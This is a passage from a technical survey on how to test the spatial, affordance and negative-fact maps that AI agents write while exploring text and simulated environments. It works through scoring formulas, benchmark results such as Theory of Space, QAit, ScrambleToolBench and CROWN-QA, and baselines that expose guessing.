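An answer such as "fridge 1" is either right or wrong. If the map contains coordinates, the tester can also measure how far off each entry is. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that explored three connected rooms containing twelve objects. Each room was a six-by-six grid. The models started with the number of rooms and the names of all the objects. No kind of object appeared twice, so the problem of the two mugs couldn't arise.

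At each step, the agent could turn, go to an object in view, or look at whatever was in the 90 degrees in front of it. It had up to twenty steps and could stop earlier. Zhang and colleagues built every layout in two versions. In the text version, looking produced descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means up to two squares away. In the vision version, it produced a rendered picture. After each step, the model had to write out a map with the coordinates of every object it had seen so far and the direction each one faced, taking its own starting point as (0, 0). It also wrote a second, smaller map of what was currently in view. (Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models knew which areas they had not yet seen, gave them correct maps, and moved objects after the exploration. Later sections take up these parts.)

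A program can compare such a map with the true state directly, which removes the reader and its mistakes from the test. The score for positions is

$$\text{position score} = \frac{K}{N}\, e^{-\text{RMSE}/L}.$$

$N$ is the number of objects in the scene and $K$ is the number in the map, so $K/N$ is the coverage. RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared distance between each object's recorded and true positions. $L$ is the root mean square of the true distances between the objects and the starting point. Dividing by $L$ makes an error of one square matter less in a large scene than in a small one. The exponential is 1 when every position is exact and falls towards 0 as the errors grow.

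Suppose the flat's four objects are at (3, 4), (0, 5), (−4, 3) and (5, 0). Each is five squares from the start, so $L = 5$. If the map has three of them, each one square off, the RMSE is 1 and the score is $0.75 \times e^{-0.2} = 0.61$. If the agent also finds the knife and places it one square off, the score rises to 0.82. A map with only three objects, all placed exactly, scores 0.75, so under this formula four slightly misplaced objects score higher than three exact ones.

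Under this formula, a model can score about 37% with only a list of the objects' names and no information about their positions. If it places every object at (0, 0), each error is that object's distance from the start, so RMSE equals $L$ and the score is $e^{-1}$.

Zhang and colleagues report the quality of the final maps for two models from late 2025. The overall score is the unweighted average of the position score, the share of object pairs with the correct relative direction, and the share of objects with the correct facing. The direction figures below are calculated from the other three columns.

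| Version | Model | Position | Direction between pairs | Facing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 75.1% | about 74% | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5% | about 76% | 92.5% | 81.4% |
| Vision | GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | about 34% | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.5% | about 62% | 32.2% | 52.1% |

Both models made fairly good maps from text and much worse ones from pictures. Objects can face only four ways, so GPT-5.2's score of 20.2% for facing direction in the vision version is no better than guessing. The overall scores exaggerate the gap between text and vision in locating objects, because they also count facing direction, which lowers the vision scores and raises the text scores.

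GPT-5.2's position score of 42.0% is hard to interpret because the formula mixes correctness with coverage. If the maps contained all twelve objects, the typical error was about 87% of $L$, hardly better than placing everything at the starting point. If they contained nine, the typical error was about 58% of $L$, which is much better. Some objects may have been missing, since Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving rooms partly unexplored. Publishing $K/N$ and the exponential part separately would resolve the ambiguity.

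### Correct entries that later go wrong

Since the models rewrote their maps at every step, Zhang and colleagues could also see how the entries changed. In the vision version, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for the positions of newly seen objects in its map of the current view, but 42.0% for positions in the final map. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped from 68.5% to 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often overwrite correct entries with incorrect ones.

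At each step, the entry for an object seen earlier passed if it was no worse than at the step before. In the vision version, GPT-5.2's position entries passed 56.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro's 62.0%. Even in the text version, both models passed only about 68% of the time. These figures are low, because a model that forgot its previous estimate and made a new one of the same quality at every step would still pass about half the time.

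But the check, as described, counts a shift of one square the same as a shift across the building, so a low score could come from many small shifts rather than from the loss of good entries. Overwriting probably isn't the only cause of the drop in GPT-5.2's score. A model has to know its own position to copy an object from its current view into the overall map, and GPT-5.2's estimates of its position scored 64.7% in the vision version, so some entries may have been wrong when they were first added.

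MAP avoids this problem because the model writes its map only once, after exploring, so there is no earlier version to spoil. An agent that updates its map as it explores is more likely to have the problem, but a tester who saves each version can find the step where an entry became wrong.

### One layout or many separate facts

A map can also get many locations right without describing a possible place. Suppose a reader says that the apple is west of the mug, the mug is west of the lamp, and the lamp is west of the apple. The first two answers may well be correct, but no layout fits all three. If the answers to all possible questions were correct, they would be consistent, because the true layout satisfies them all. But a quiz covers only a sample of those questions, and a reader can do well on it by looking up one entry at a time without combining them.

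Questions about receptacles can't reveal this problem. "Apple 1 is in fridge 1" and "mug 1 is on countertop 1" are compatible wherever the fridge and countertop stand, and the only possible contradiction is an object in two places. Questions about the direction from one object to another are more demanding. Twelve objects form 66 pairs, but eleven relations, such as the exact offset of each object from the one before it, are enough to fix the whole layout. If the map contains only those eleven, the reader has to work out the other 55. The directions also must not depend on where the agent is standing. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a video-based test, accepts "which direction is the kitchen relative to the living room?" as a question about the overall layout but rejects "is the kitchen to your left or right?" because the answer depends on the viewer's current heading.

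*Theory of Space* includes questions of this kind, with half the marks for direction and half for distance. The models answered them from their exploration history instead of from the written map. After the models explored by themselves, GPT-5.2 scored 68.8% in the text version and 40.0% in the vision version, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.0% and 56.3%. Three people who tried a few of the scenes averaged 87.8% and 94.5%. Each model also wrote two maps at every step, one of its current view and one of the whole environment, and comparing them gives more direct evidence of inconsistency. The positional agreement between GPT-5.2's two maps was 58.7% in the vision version, compared with 86.0% in the text version.

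*SpatialText* (2026), which tests models on written descriptions of spaces, found a similar weakness. Models retrieved single relations from the text almost perfectly, but they did much worse when they had to take another perspective, and they struggled to combine relations into one layout. How the map presents the relations seems to matter too. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models the layout of a fictional map as coordinates or as a chain in which each object's position was relative to the previous one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old, made substantially more errors with the chain than with coordinates.

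Another advantage of coordinates is that a list with one pair for each object always describes a single layout, even if it's wrong, whereas a list of relations can contradict itself. *R³L* (2026), a method for arranging objects in 3D scenes, is based partly on this reasoning. Distances that a model guesses pair by pair may be inconsistent, so the method has the model write out an explicit map and check its guesses against it.

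A tester can measure consistency without knowing the true state of the environment. *LASAR* (2026) asks for the same fact in different ways, such as "Is the sofa to the left of the lamp?" and "Is the lamp to the right of the sofa?", and computes the share of answer pairs that agree. If a reader answers three versions of a question with yes, yes and no, one of the three pairs agrees. The score is only useful alongside accuracy, because a reader that always answers yes gets a perfect score.

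### Maps that give several possible places

All the maps so far give one place for each object or none. The agent in the flat wrote nothing for knife 1, but it could have recorded that the knife wasn't in the three receptacles it had searched. The record that Kumar and colleagues built for ALFWorld keeps this information as a list of probabilities. At first, every receptacle where the engine could have placed the object gets the same probability. If the agent searches a receptacle and doesn't find the object, that receptacle's probability drops to zero and the others are scaled up so that the total is still 1. If the agent finds the object, the probability of the receptacle it is in becomes 1.

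Suppose the knife is equally likely to start in any of the flat's six receptacles, so each has a probability of 1/6. The agent looks in fridge 1 and on countertop 1 and desk 1 and doesn't find it. The probability is then 1/3 each for drawer 1, microwave 1 and the locked drawer 2. A reader with this map can rule out three receptacles but can't tell which of the other three holds the knife.

Kumar and colleagues found that such lists help agents complete tasks. The two smaller models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, did better in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with the probabilities than with a record of only what they had seen. In another experiment, they changed ALFWorld so that some receptacles were much more likely than others to contain the object. Agents given the probabilities succeeded about as often as agents given an unordered list of the possible places, but in fewer steps.

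Kumar and colleagues wrote the update rules for these lists by hand and took the possible places from the engine, which is help that an exploring agent wouldn't have. In one task, an agent using Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the list, the agent searched the fridge, shelves and drawers until it ran out of steps. It found the egg when given the list, partly because the list left out places where ALFWorld never puts eggs. So the results show that accurate probabilities are useful, but not that an agent could produce them by exploring.

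Scoring such a map only on its top-ranked place throws away most of the information and is arbitrary when several places are tied. Scoring it by the probability it gives to the true place rewards false certainty. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three drawers. An agent that writes down these figures scores $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$ on average, while one that claims to be certain of the first drawer scores 0.50.

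The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, avoids this. It is the sum, over all places, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for the place where the object is and 0 for the others), so lower is better. In the example with three drawers, the accurate figures score 0.62 on average and the false certainty scores 1.00. For the knife in the flat, the map with three equal probabilities scores $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 0.67$. A map that gave drawer 1 a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave the fridge a probability of 1 would score 2.

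A score of 0.67 is the best that this agent's evidence can justify, though it looks mediocre. To account for this, the tester can run the update rule on the agent's history and use the resulting probabilities as a second answer key. The map with three equal probabilities matches this key exactly, while a map that names drawer 1 with certainty goes beyond what the agent could know.

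## Affordance questions: what an action does to an object

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, the psychologist James Gibson used "affordances" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, and the brink of a cliff affords falling off. Affordances depend on the animal as well as the object, since a seat for an adult may be too high for a child. But they don't change with what the animal wants at the time, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone with nothing to post.

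Gibson believed animals can usually perceive affordances just by looking, although they sometimes get them wrong, as when a person walks into a closed glass door. Liu and colleagues cite this theory as one of the inspirations for MAP. But an agent in a text game can't look at a fridge's handle or hinges. It has only the name "fridge 1" and the replies to its commands, so it must guess what the fridge does or, as in MAP, find out by trying.

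Map tests use the word in the narrower sense of an action together with its conditions (the precondition) and its effect. Planning programs describe actions in the same way. In PDDL, a common language for planning problems, the definition of an action has slots for its parameters, its precondition and its effect, as the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* sets out. ALFWorld's rules are in PDDL too. In the flat with two unopened containers, the rule for opening a receptacle $r$ might be

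$$\underbrace{\text{at}(r)\wedge\text{openable}(r)\wedge\text{closed}(r)\wedge\neg\text{locked}(r)}_{\text{precondition}}\;\longrightarrow\;\underbrace{\text{open}(r)\wedge\neg\text{closed}(r)}_{\text{effect}}$$

In words, the command works if the agent is at the receptacle and the receptacle is openable, closed and not locked. Being openable is a permanent property of a fridge, while being closed or locked is a state that can change. The rules in *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system for household tasks, treat "openable" and "heatable" as properties and "opened" and "isHot" as states.

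### Finding the correct answer

A location fact such as "apple 1 is in fridge 1" can be checked against the engine's list of what is true at that moment. An affordance covers every state that meets an action's precondition, including states that never occur. The list can't contain all of these, so the answer key also needs the engine's rules or a trial run in a copy of the environment. Liu and colleagues mention only the engine's internal state as the source of their answers and don't describe this step.

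A trial run gives the outcome of a command in one state. For example, the command fails if drawer 2 is locked. The rule also gives the reason and what would have to change for the command to succeed. To ask about reasons, a tester can use a plan validator, a program that checks a series of actions against the rules one by one. The validator in *SCOPE* reports which action fails first and which conditions were missing.

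The tester also has to decide what counts as the effect. When an agent in ALFWorld opens a fridge, the reply lists what is inside, so "the agent sees an apple" is a reasonable answer to "What happens when the agent opens fridge 1?" But this is a location fact, and someone reading the map could give it even if the map had no entry about opening anything. Asking whether the fridge ends up open is a cleaner test. Some effects are also easy to miss because the reply only confirms the action. After heating an apple, for example, the agent has to examine it to read that it is hot.

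Preconditions are harder to discover than effects. Because ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for any failed command, an agent that fails to heat an apple doesn't learn whether it should have been holding the apple, standing at the microwave or using different words. A successful command shows that the conditions at that moment were sufficient, but not which were necessary. If the agent opens the fridge with empty hands, it doesn't know whether it could have done so while carrying a mug. It would have to try again with only that one thing changed, and an exploration of ten steps allows few such experiments.

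An agent can sometimes learn whether a command would work without trying it. Some engines can list the currently valid commands, and Liu and colleagues' prompt for the task stage tells the agent to check this list. If "open drawer 1" is on it, the agent knows that the command would work. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agents with such lists, but found that the agents quickly overfitted without learning affordances or preconditions. These agents completed no tasks when moved to the 3D version of the environment. A tester should therefore report whether the agent had a list of valid commands while exploring, because an agent with the list can fill its map with correct entries about conditions it never tested.

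### Fridge 1, drawer 2 and microwave 1

Three questions about opening something look much alike. The tester can ask what happened when the agent tried to open a receptacle, what would happen if it tried now, or what would happen with a receptacle it has never touched. The flat has an example of each situation:

| Receptacle | What happened when the agent tried to open it? | What would happen if the agent tried now? | What the map contains |
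|---|---|---|---|
| fridge 1 | it opened | it would open, because the agent shut it again | it opens; apple 1 is inside |
| drawer 2 | it stayed shut, because it was locked | it would stay shut, because it is still locked | it is locked |
| microwave 1 | the agent never tried | it would open | its name and room |

The reader can copy an answer directly from the record only if the question is about something that already happened. For such a question, the reader finds the entry for fridge 1 or drawer 2 and repeats it, so a correct answer shows that the agent recorded the result and the reader found it.

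To predict what would happen now, the reader also needs the current state. The map doesn't record that the agent shut the fridge. If the agent had left it open, the map could be the same but the command would change nothing, so a reader that answers "it would open" is right partly by luck. The entry for drawer 2 is more useful because it records the state that blocks the command, but it will be out of date as soon as the agent unlocks the drawer.

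For microwave 1, the reader has to generalize from the fridge, from a rule about receptacles or from what it knows about microwaves. It will probably answer correctly, but the agent's exploration will have contributed little. Generalizing from the map can also produce wrong answers. The agent tried only one drawer, which was locked, so a reader might expect drawer 1 to be locked too, but drawer 1 opens and has a knife inside.

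MAP's general rules, which the agent collects before it sees a particular room, might help answer questions about untouched objects. But Liu and colleagues gave the reader only the map of the room. If their quiz included untouched objects, the reader must have relied on common sense or on similar objects in the map.

Their sample question, "What happens when you open the fridge?", could have any of the three meanings. The wording also gives away that the fridge opens, which "tries to open" would avoid. A tester can remove the ambiguity by naming the moment and reporting separate scores for recorded effects, effects in the current state and effects on untouched objects. (These also differ in what they reveal about an agent's grasp of causes, which a later section takes up.)

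### Why affordances are easy to guess

Common sense can help with any type of question, but it probably helps most with affordances, because practically every fridge opens, whereas people keep mugs in many different places. Affordances are also regular in ALFWorld, whose rooms come from AI2-THOR, a 3D household simulator that ties properties such as "openable" to the type of object. A reader that knows what fridges generally do therefore knows what any fridge in ALFWorld can do.

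An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. They removed the affordances from the maps and had three models attempt ALFWorld tasks. The success rate dropped from 71.5% to 62.3% for the smallest model, from 78.0% to 76.0% for the middle one, and from 84.0% to 83.3% for the largest, a loss of about one of the 134 test games. Removing the spatial layout instead lowered success rates further at every size, to 56.6%, 74.3% and 80.0%. The larger models may have needed the affordances less because they had already learned what household objects do. MAP's general rules could also have made up for some of the missing entries.

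Common sense helps much less with states that vary between environments, such as whether a door is locked. This may partly explain why property questions were the hardest type in Task-to-Quiz.

An affordance score therefore means little without the blind baseline. Suppose common sense gives the right answer to 80 out of 100 affordance questions. If the map records half of the 20 exceptions and does no harm elsewhere, the reader with the map gets 90 right. That looks excellent, but the map has closed only half of the gap between the blind reader and a perfect score:

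$$\frac{90-80}{100-80} = 0.5.$$

One remedy is to ask about more exceptions, such as locked drawers or lamps that don't turn on. If the usual answer is wrong half the time, a reader that always gives it scores 50%. The tester can also give objects invented names, or change which command has which effect in each environment. An invented name removes the reader's main clue without changing the affordance. This fits Gibson's argument that people don't need to classify an object to perceive its uses, and that if you know what you can do with it, "you can call it whatever you please".

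But invented names also make exploring harder, because agents use names to decide what to try. A lower score might come from worse exploration. To avoid this, the tester can let the agent explore with ordinary names and replace them afterwards, in both the map and the questions. "Fridge 1" might become "blick 1". The tester would have to rename the apple as well, since a container with an apple in it is easy to recognize as a fridge. The reader could still learn from the map that blick 1 opens, but could no longer guess it so easily.

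### Invented names in QAit

Yuan, Côté and colleagues used invented names in QAit, an early question set, in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (2019). Its games take place in simple houses that TextWorld generates at random. The agent receives a question, explores for up to 80 steps and then answers. Location questions ask where an object is, existence questions ask whether the house contains a certain object, and attribute questions ask whether an object is, for example, edible, sharp or openable. Unlike in a map test, the agent knows the question before it explores and doesn't have to write a map.

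Only the attribute questions use invented names. With familiar names, an agent could learn that apples are always edible and answer without looking for one. In the sample game, the question is "Is ghargh edible?" The agent finds a red ghargh on a kitchen counter and tries to eat it, but the game replies that the agent has to take it first. The agent picks up the ghargh, eats it and answers yes. Eating the ghargh uses it up, so a map made afterwards would have to record both that it was edible and that it is gone.

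Yuan and colleagues also worked out what an agent must do to learn each attribute. To test whether an object is sharp, the agent has to hold it and some uncut food, then try to cut the food. To test whether something is a heat source, the agent has to stand next to it and try to cook something raw. Sometimes an indirect test is enough. All sharp objects in QAit are portable, so if the agent can't pick something up, it isn't sharp. These conditions serve the same purpose as the prerequisite checks in Task-to-Quiz. Answering an affordance question can require much more than answering a location question, where the agent only has to see the object.

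The conditions exposed memorization that accuracy alone would have hidden. Agents trained on ten games or fewer answered almost all the attribute questions in those games correctly, but their score for gathering sufficient evidence stayed below 0.1 out of 1. They had memorized which invented words went with which answers. On 500 new games they got 50% to 54% right, and guessing gives 50%. Invented names therefore prevent agents from relying on memorized answers only if the tester keeps changing the names.

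The difficulty was mostly in exploration. Yuan and colleagues also trained a separate reading program and gave it the full text of a run that was certain to contain the evidence. It answered 93.2% of the attribute questions correctly, compared with 86.4% of the location questions. Attribute questions were therefore easy for a reader with a complete record, but the agents rarely produced one. All these programs were small networks that predate large language models, so the scores don't indicate how well current agents would do, but a map test could run the same comparison. If a reader does well with a complete record but badly with the agent's own map, the map is probably missing evidence.

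Later question sets didn't always keep the invented names. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (2021) generated questions about locations, objects and attributes in existing text games. One example is a question about the attributes of a large pizza box, which a reader could partly guess.

### Tools with scrambled names

QAit disguises the objects, but its commands keep their ordinary meanings, so an agent can still infer what "eat" probably does. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) disguises the actions instead. It simulates a computer with 28 tools for jobs such as listing files or checking a network connection. The agent has to use these tools to find and submit a piece of information, such as the ID of a corrupted log file.

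In the ordinary version, the tools have meaningful names. In the scrambled version, each tool gets a random code such as "fn_3d8a", and the codes change from one episode to the next. The inputs have generic names, the labels in the output are disguised, and two random codes stand for success and failure. The agent doesn't know which inputs a tool takes until it calls the tool incorrectly and gets an error message that lists them. Only the three commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their plain names.

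Each episode has five tasks of up to 100 actions each, and the agent keeps its full history from one task to the next. An episode is complete only if the agent solves all five. Toh and colleagues ran 15 models on 20 episodes each. The models completed an average of 93% of their episodes with meaningful names and 32% with scrambled names. The average number of tasks solved per episode fell less steeply, from 4.88 to 2.31.

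The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Episodes completed, ordinary names | Episodes completed, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% |

Even the three models that completed every episode benefited from meaningful names. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 25 actions per episode with them and 81 without, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 26 with them and 116 without. Without meaningful names, the models could still work out what the tools did by trying them, but this took three to four and a half times as many actions.

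These results measure completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about affordance questions. An agent can work out what every tool does and still fail the task, or it can succeed after learning only the few tools it needs. Across the scrambled conditions, GPT-5.4 ended all its failed episodes itself instead of running out of actions, so its low score partly reflects giving up. The results do show that success with ordinary names is poor evidence that an agent can learn what tools do by observation, since five of the 15 models completed every episode with ordinary names but at most 60% with scrambled ones.

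Scrambling also makes the difference between tried and untried actions much sharper. Nine of the 28 tools take no inputs, so one call shows what each does. The other 19 need two calls, one to get the list of inputs and one to use them, so trying the whole set takes 47 calls. By the end of the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had successfully used about 21 tools on average and Claude Sonnet 5 about 22. A reader could make a good guess about the remaining six or seven if they had ordinary names, but with random codes the right answer to a question about any of them would usually be "non-answerable".

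Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a memory for recording what each tool seemed to do, what inputs it needed and how confident the model was. This memory is very close to a map of affordances. In the scrambled version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 17 of its 20 episodes with the memory and 12 without it, while Qwen 3.6 27B completed 12 and 11. The other two models had already completed all 20 without it. Again, these figures measure how much the memory helped with tasks. A tester could also find out how many entries were correct by checking them against the benchmark's record of which tool each code stands for.

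## Negative questions: telling "absent" from "not checked"

Suppose a negative question asks whether there is a knife in the kitchen. If the map doesn't list one, it can be in one of three states:

| What the map records | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| The agent searched all four receptacles in the kitchen and found no knife | no |
| Nothing about a knife, and nothing about which receptacles the agent searched | depends on how the reader treats missing entries |
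| No knife in fridge 1 or on countertop 1; drawer 1 and microwave 1 unopened | unknown |

The agent's map of the flat matches the middle row, so the reader has to decide what the missing entry means. A second flat could be identical except that drawer 1 is empty. An agent that takes the same steps in both flats would leave the drawer shut and write the same map. The reader can't tell the flats apart from that map, so if it answers "no", it is right about one and wrong about the other.

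### Closed-world, open-world and local closure

Databases have the same problem. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways of treating a missing fact. Under the closed-world reading, the missing fact is false, so if an airline's database has no entry for flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the flight doesn't go there. Under the open-world reading, the missing fact is unknown.

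One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a table of four entries showing who teaches whom. Two of the teachers teach student B. Asked who doesn't teach B, most people would name the other two. The open-world reading names nobody, because the table doesn't rule out that they teach B as well. To get the expected answer, the database would also have to list the eight pairs in which the teacher doesn't teach the student. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so listing them all is rarely practical. The closed-world reading adds them automatically. In symbols, it answers questions from

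$$DB \cup \{\neg f : DB \nvdash f\},$$

which is the database $DB$ plus the negation of every simple fact $f$ that doesn't follow from it.

This only works if the database has no gaps. Reiter thought most applications met this condition, and an airline does know its own flights. But an agent with ten steps to explore a room usually doesn't know everything in it.

The closed-world reading can also contradict the database. Suppose a map records that knife 1 is in drawer 1 or in microwave 1. The map doesn't imply either location individually, so the closed-world reading treats both as false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter proved that plain facts and simple if-then rules never cause this problem. But a map that lists several possible places for an object, like the ones in the section on location questions, contains "or" entries of this kind.

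A middle course is to treat missing facts as false only where the agent has complete information. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planning program for Unix that does this. The command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. After running it on a directory with two files, the program records that the directory contains those files and no others. It can't store a negative fact for every file name that might exist, so it keeps a second database of where its information is complete. If a fact isn't in the main database, the program checks whether the second database covers it. If so, the program treats the fact as false, and otherwise as unknown.

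For the flat, the second database would cover the contents of fridge 1, countertop 1 and desk 1. "Knife 1 is in fridge 1" would then be false, and "knife 1 is in drawer 1" would be unknown.

Complete information can become incomplete again. If the program knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows every length. Moving in a new file of unknown length has the same effect, but moving a file out leaves the information complete. Golden and colleagues assumed that nothing else changes the environment unnoticed. This assumption is reasonable in ALFWorld, where objects stay put unless the agent moves them. In a building like RoomKG, where half the objects move by themselves, a record that a room contains no knife can soon be out of date.

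### When an ALFWorld agent can say "no"

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, applied local closure to ALFWorld. Their program, GAVA, decides whether to believe a person who tells the agent where an object is. It treats the claim as false only under three conditions:

1. The agent has inspected the place.
2. The environment has returned a complete list of what is there.
3. The object isn't on the list.

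ALFWorld lists all the visible contents when the agent reaches an open surface or opens a container. In one example, a simulated person says that saltshaker 1 is at cabinet 2. The agent goes there and reads that the cabinet is closed, which doesn't show whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the cabinet, reads that it contains a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

Cheng and colleagues tested the program on 972 claims, half of them true. It judged every claim correctly, as it should when the lists are complete and its rules are fixed. When they stopped it from using absence as evidence, it still accepted the true claims after seeing the objects, but it couldn't reject any false ones. It therefore settled only half of the claims. All of its definite answers were still correct, so a tester who measured only their accuracy would have noticed no change.

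A question about a whole room is more demanding, because the three conditions must hold for every receptacle in it. The agent also needs a full list of the receptacles, which ALFWorld's opening message provides. Applied to the flat, the conditions give these results:

| Question | Searched | Not searched | The answer "no" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a knife in fridge 1? | fridge 1 | none | true and supported |
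| Is there a knife in the bedroom? | desk 1 | drawer 2 (locked) | true but unsupported |
| Is there a knife in the kitchen? | fridge 1, countertop 1 | drawer 1, microwave 1 | false and unsupported |

An agent needs to see an object only once to answer "yes", but it must search the whole room to answer "no", and MAP's ten exploration steps often don't allow a full search.

Finding a particular object in one place also supports a "no" about whether it is somewhere else. If mug 1 is on the kitchen countertop, it isn't in the bedroom, even though nobody has searched drawer 2. A different mug could still be in the bedroom. GAVA doesn't use this kind of evidence to rule out other receptacles, because ALFWorld can list the same object under two receptacles that share a location.

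A written map also needs to keep the complete list. In the alarm clock episode described earlier, the agent saw ten objects on the desk, but a map written for that task might mention only the clock. The agent could tell which objects weren't on the desk, but someone reading the map couldn't unless it listed all ten objects and marked the list as complete. For the flat, two extra lines would be enough: "Contents listed in full: fridge 1, countertop 1, desk 1" and "Not opened: drawer 1, microwave 1, drawer 2".

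MAP's results don't show whether its maps distinguish "absent" from "not checked", because its negative questions covered only explored places. In those places, a missing entry usually means absence, so a reader could score very well by treating every missing entry as a "no". To test the distinction, the quiz also has to ask about unsearched places and accept "unknown" as an answer.

### Why always answering "no" scores well

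Most objects are absent from most places. The flat has four objects and six receptacles, so there are 24 questions of the form "Is apple 1 in fridge 1?" The answer is "yes" for four of them and "no" for the other 20. A reader that always says "no" scores $20/24 = 83\%$ without looking at the map.

If each object is in exactly one of $R$ receptacles, the share of "no" answers is $(R-1)/R$. This is 93% with fourteen receptacles and 98% for questions about RoomKG's 49 rooms. The useless strategy of always answering "no" therefore scores higher in a larger environment.

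Balanced accuracy removes the advantage by averaging the accuracy on questions with each correct answer:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{accuracy on "yes" questions} + \text{accuracy on "no" questions}\right).$$

A reader that always answers "no" scores 0% on the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and 100% on those whose correct answer is "no", so its balanced accuracy is 50%. If the answer key also contains "unknown", the tester averages the accuracies for the three answers, and a reader that always gives the same answer scores 33%.

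The choice of key matters just as much. The table below gives results on the 24 questions for three readers. The first always answers "no". The second has the agent's map and uses the closed-world reading. The third has the same map with the two extra lines about searched and unopened receptacles, and answers "unknown" where the map doesn't settle the question. In the answerability key, "unknown" is the correct answer to the three questions that ask whether the knife is in drawer 1, microwave 1 or drawer 2.

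| Reader | True-state key: accuracy | True-state key: balanced | Answerability key: accuracy | Answerability key: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 83% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Map, closed-world reading | 96% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| Map with search record | 88% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

With the true-state key, the closed-world reader scores higher than the reader that answers only what the map supports. Both miss the knife in drawer 1, but the closed-world reader gets two points for correctly guessing that the knife isn't in microwave 1 or drawer 2. Balanced accuracy reduces its lead but doesn't remove it. The ranking reverses only when "unknown" becomes the correct answer to questions the agent's exploration didn't settle, as in Task-to-Quiz.

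Balanced accuracy also doesn't stop a reader from using common sense. Cheng and colleagues paired each true claim with a false one about the same object, so always accepting or always rejecting scores 50%. But they could often pick out the true claim from the receptacle it named, by counting where such objects had been in ALFWorld's training rooms. These counts favoured the true claim in 71 of 85 pairs (84%) from one set of rooms and 69 of 77 (90%) from another.

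A stronger method is to ask the same question twice, with evidence that supports a different answer each time, and give credit only if both answers are right. A reader that looks only at the question gives the same answer both times, so it scores zero.

### CROWN-QA: the same facts from a complete or incomplete source

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, used such pairs in a set of questions called CROWN-QA. It tests language models on written records rather than on maps, but the problem is the same. One question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The evidence is a list of three titles without that phrase. The two versions of the question differ only in the source of the list. The answer is "no" when the list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings and "unknown" when it comes from a "highlights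 digest".

These 2,500 pairs use invented records about subjects such as medicine, grants and university courses. The source behind the "unknown" version is incomplete in half of the pairs, and in the rest it is complete but covers too little to answer the question. For example, the question may be about all of a conference's papers when the index covers only the main track. Similarly, a full search of the bedroom wouldn't show whether there is a knife in the kitchen.

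Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. They first asked for answers without explaining when a "no" is justified, then added that rule and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows both kinds of error, balanced accuracy over "no" and "unknown" answers, and the share of pairs with both answers right.

| Model | Prompt | "No" instead of "unknown" | "Unknown" instead of "no" | Balanced accuracy | Pairs right |
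|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | no rule | 37.2% | 21.6% | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 83.9% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no rule | 40.8% | 11.8% | 73.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | no rule | 76.0% | 0.9% | 61.5% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 85.2% | 70.9% |

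Without the rule, all three models answered "no" too often. Gemma's balanced accuracy was 61.5%, but it got fewer than a quarter of the pairs right because it usually answered "no" to both versions. The models almost never got both versions of a pair wrong, so the percentage of pairs right is about twice the balanced accuracy minus 100. The pair score therefore adds little information here, but it shows more clearly how close a model is to always giving the same answer.

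Wording had a large effect that the averages don't show. On pairs in which one source was incomplete rather than too narrow, models that had the rule and reasoned step by step got 95% to 100% right if the evidence stated whether the list was complete. They got only 6% to 15% right if they had to infer this from the type of source, as with the highlights digest. They nearly always recognized the complete source but also treated the incomplete one as complete.

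This suggests that MAP's maps are in the worst format for negative questions, because they don't state what the agent searched. The evidence is indirect, though. Min and colleagues' labels come from the program that generated the pairs, and people might disagree about whether an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary" is complete. The pattern recurred with real conference proceedings. When the models were given the rule and told to reason, they correctly answered "unknown" for 94% to 100% of the lists that were complete but too narrow, but for only 3% to 67% of the incomplete ones.

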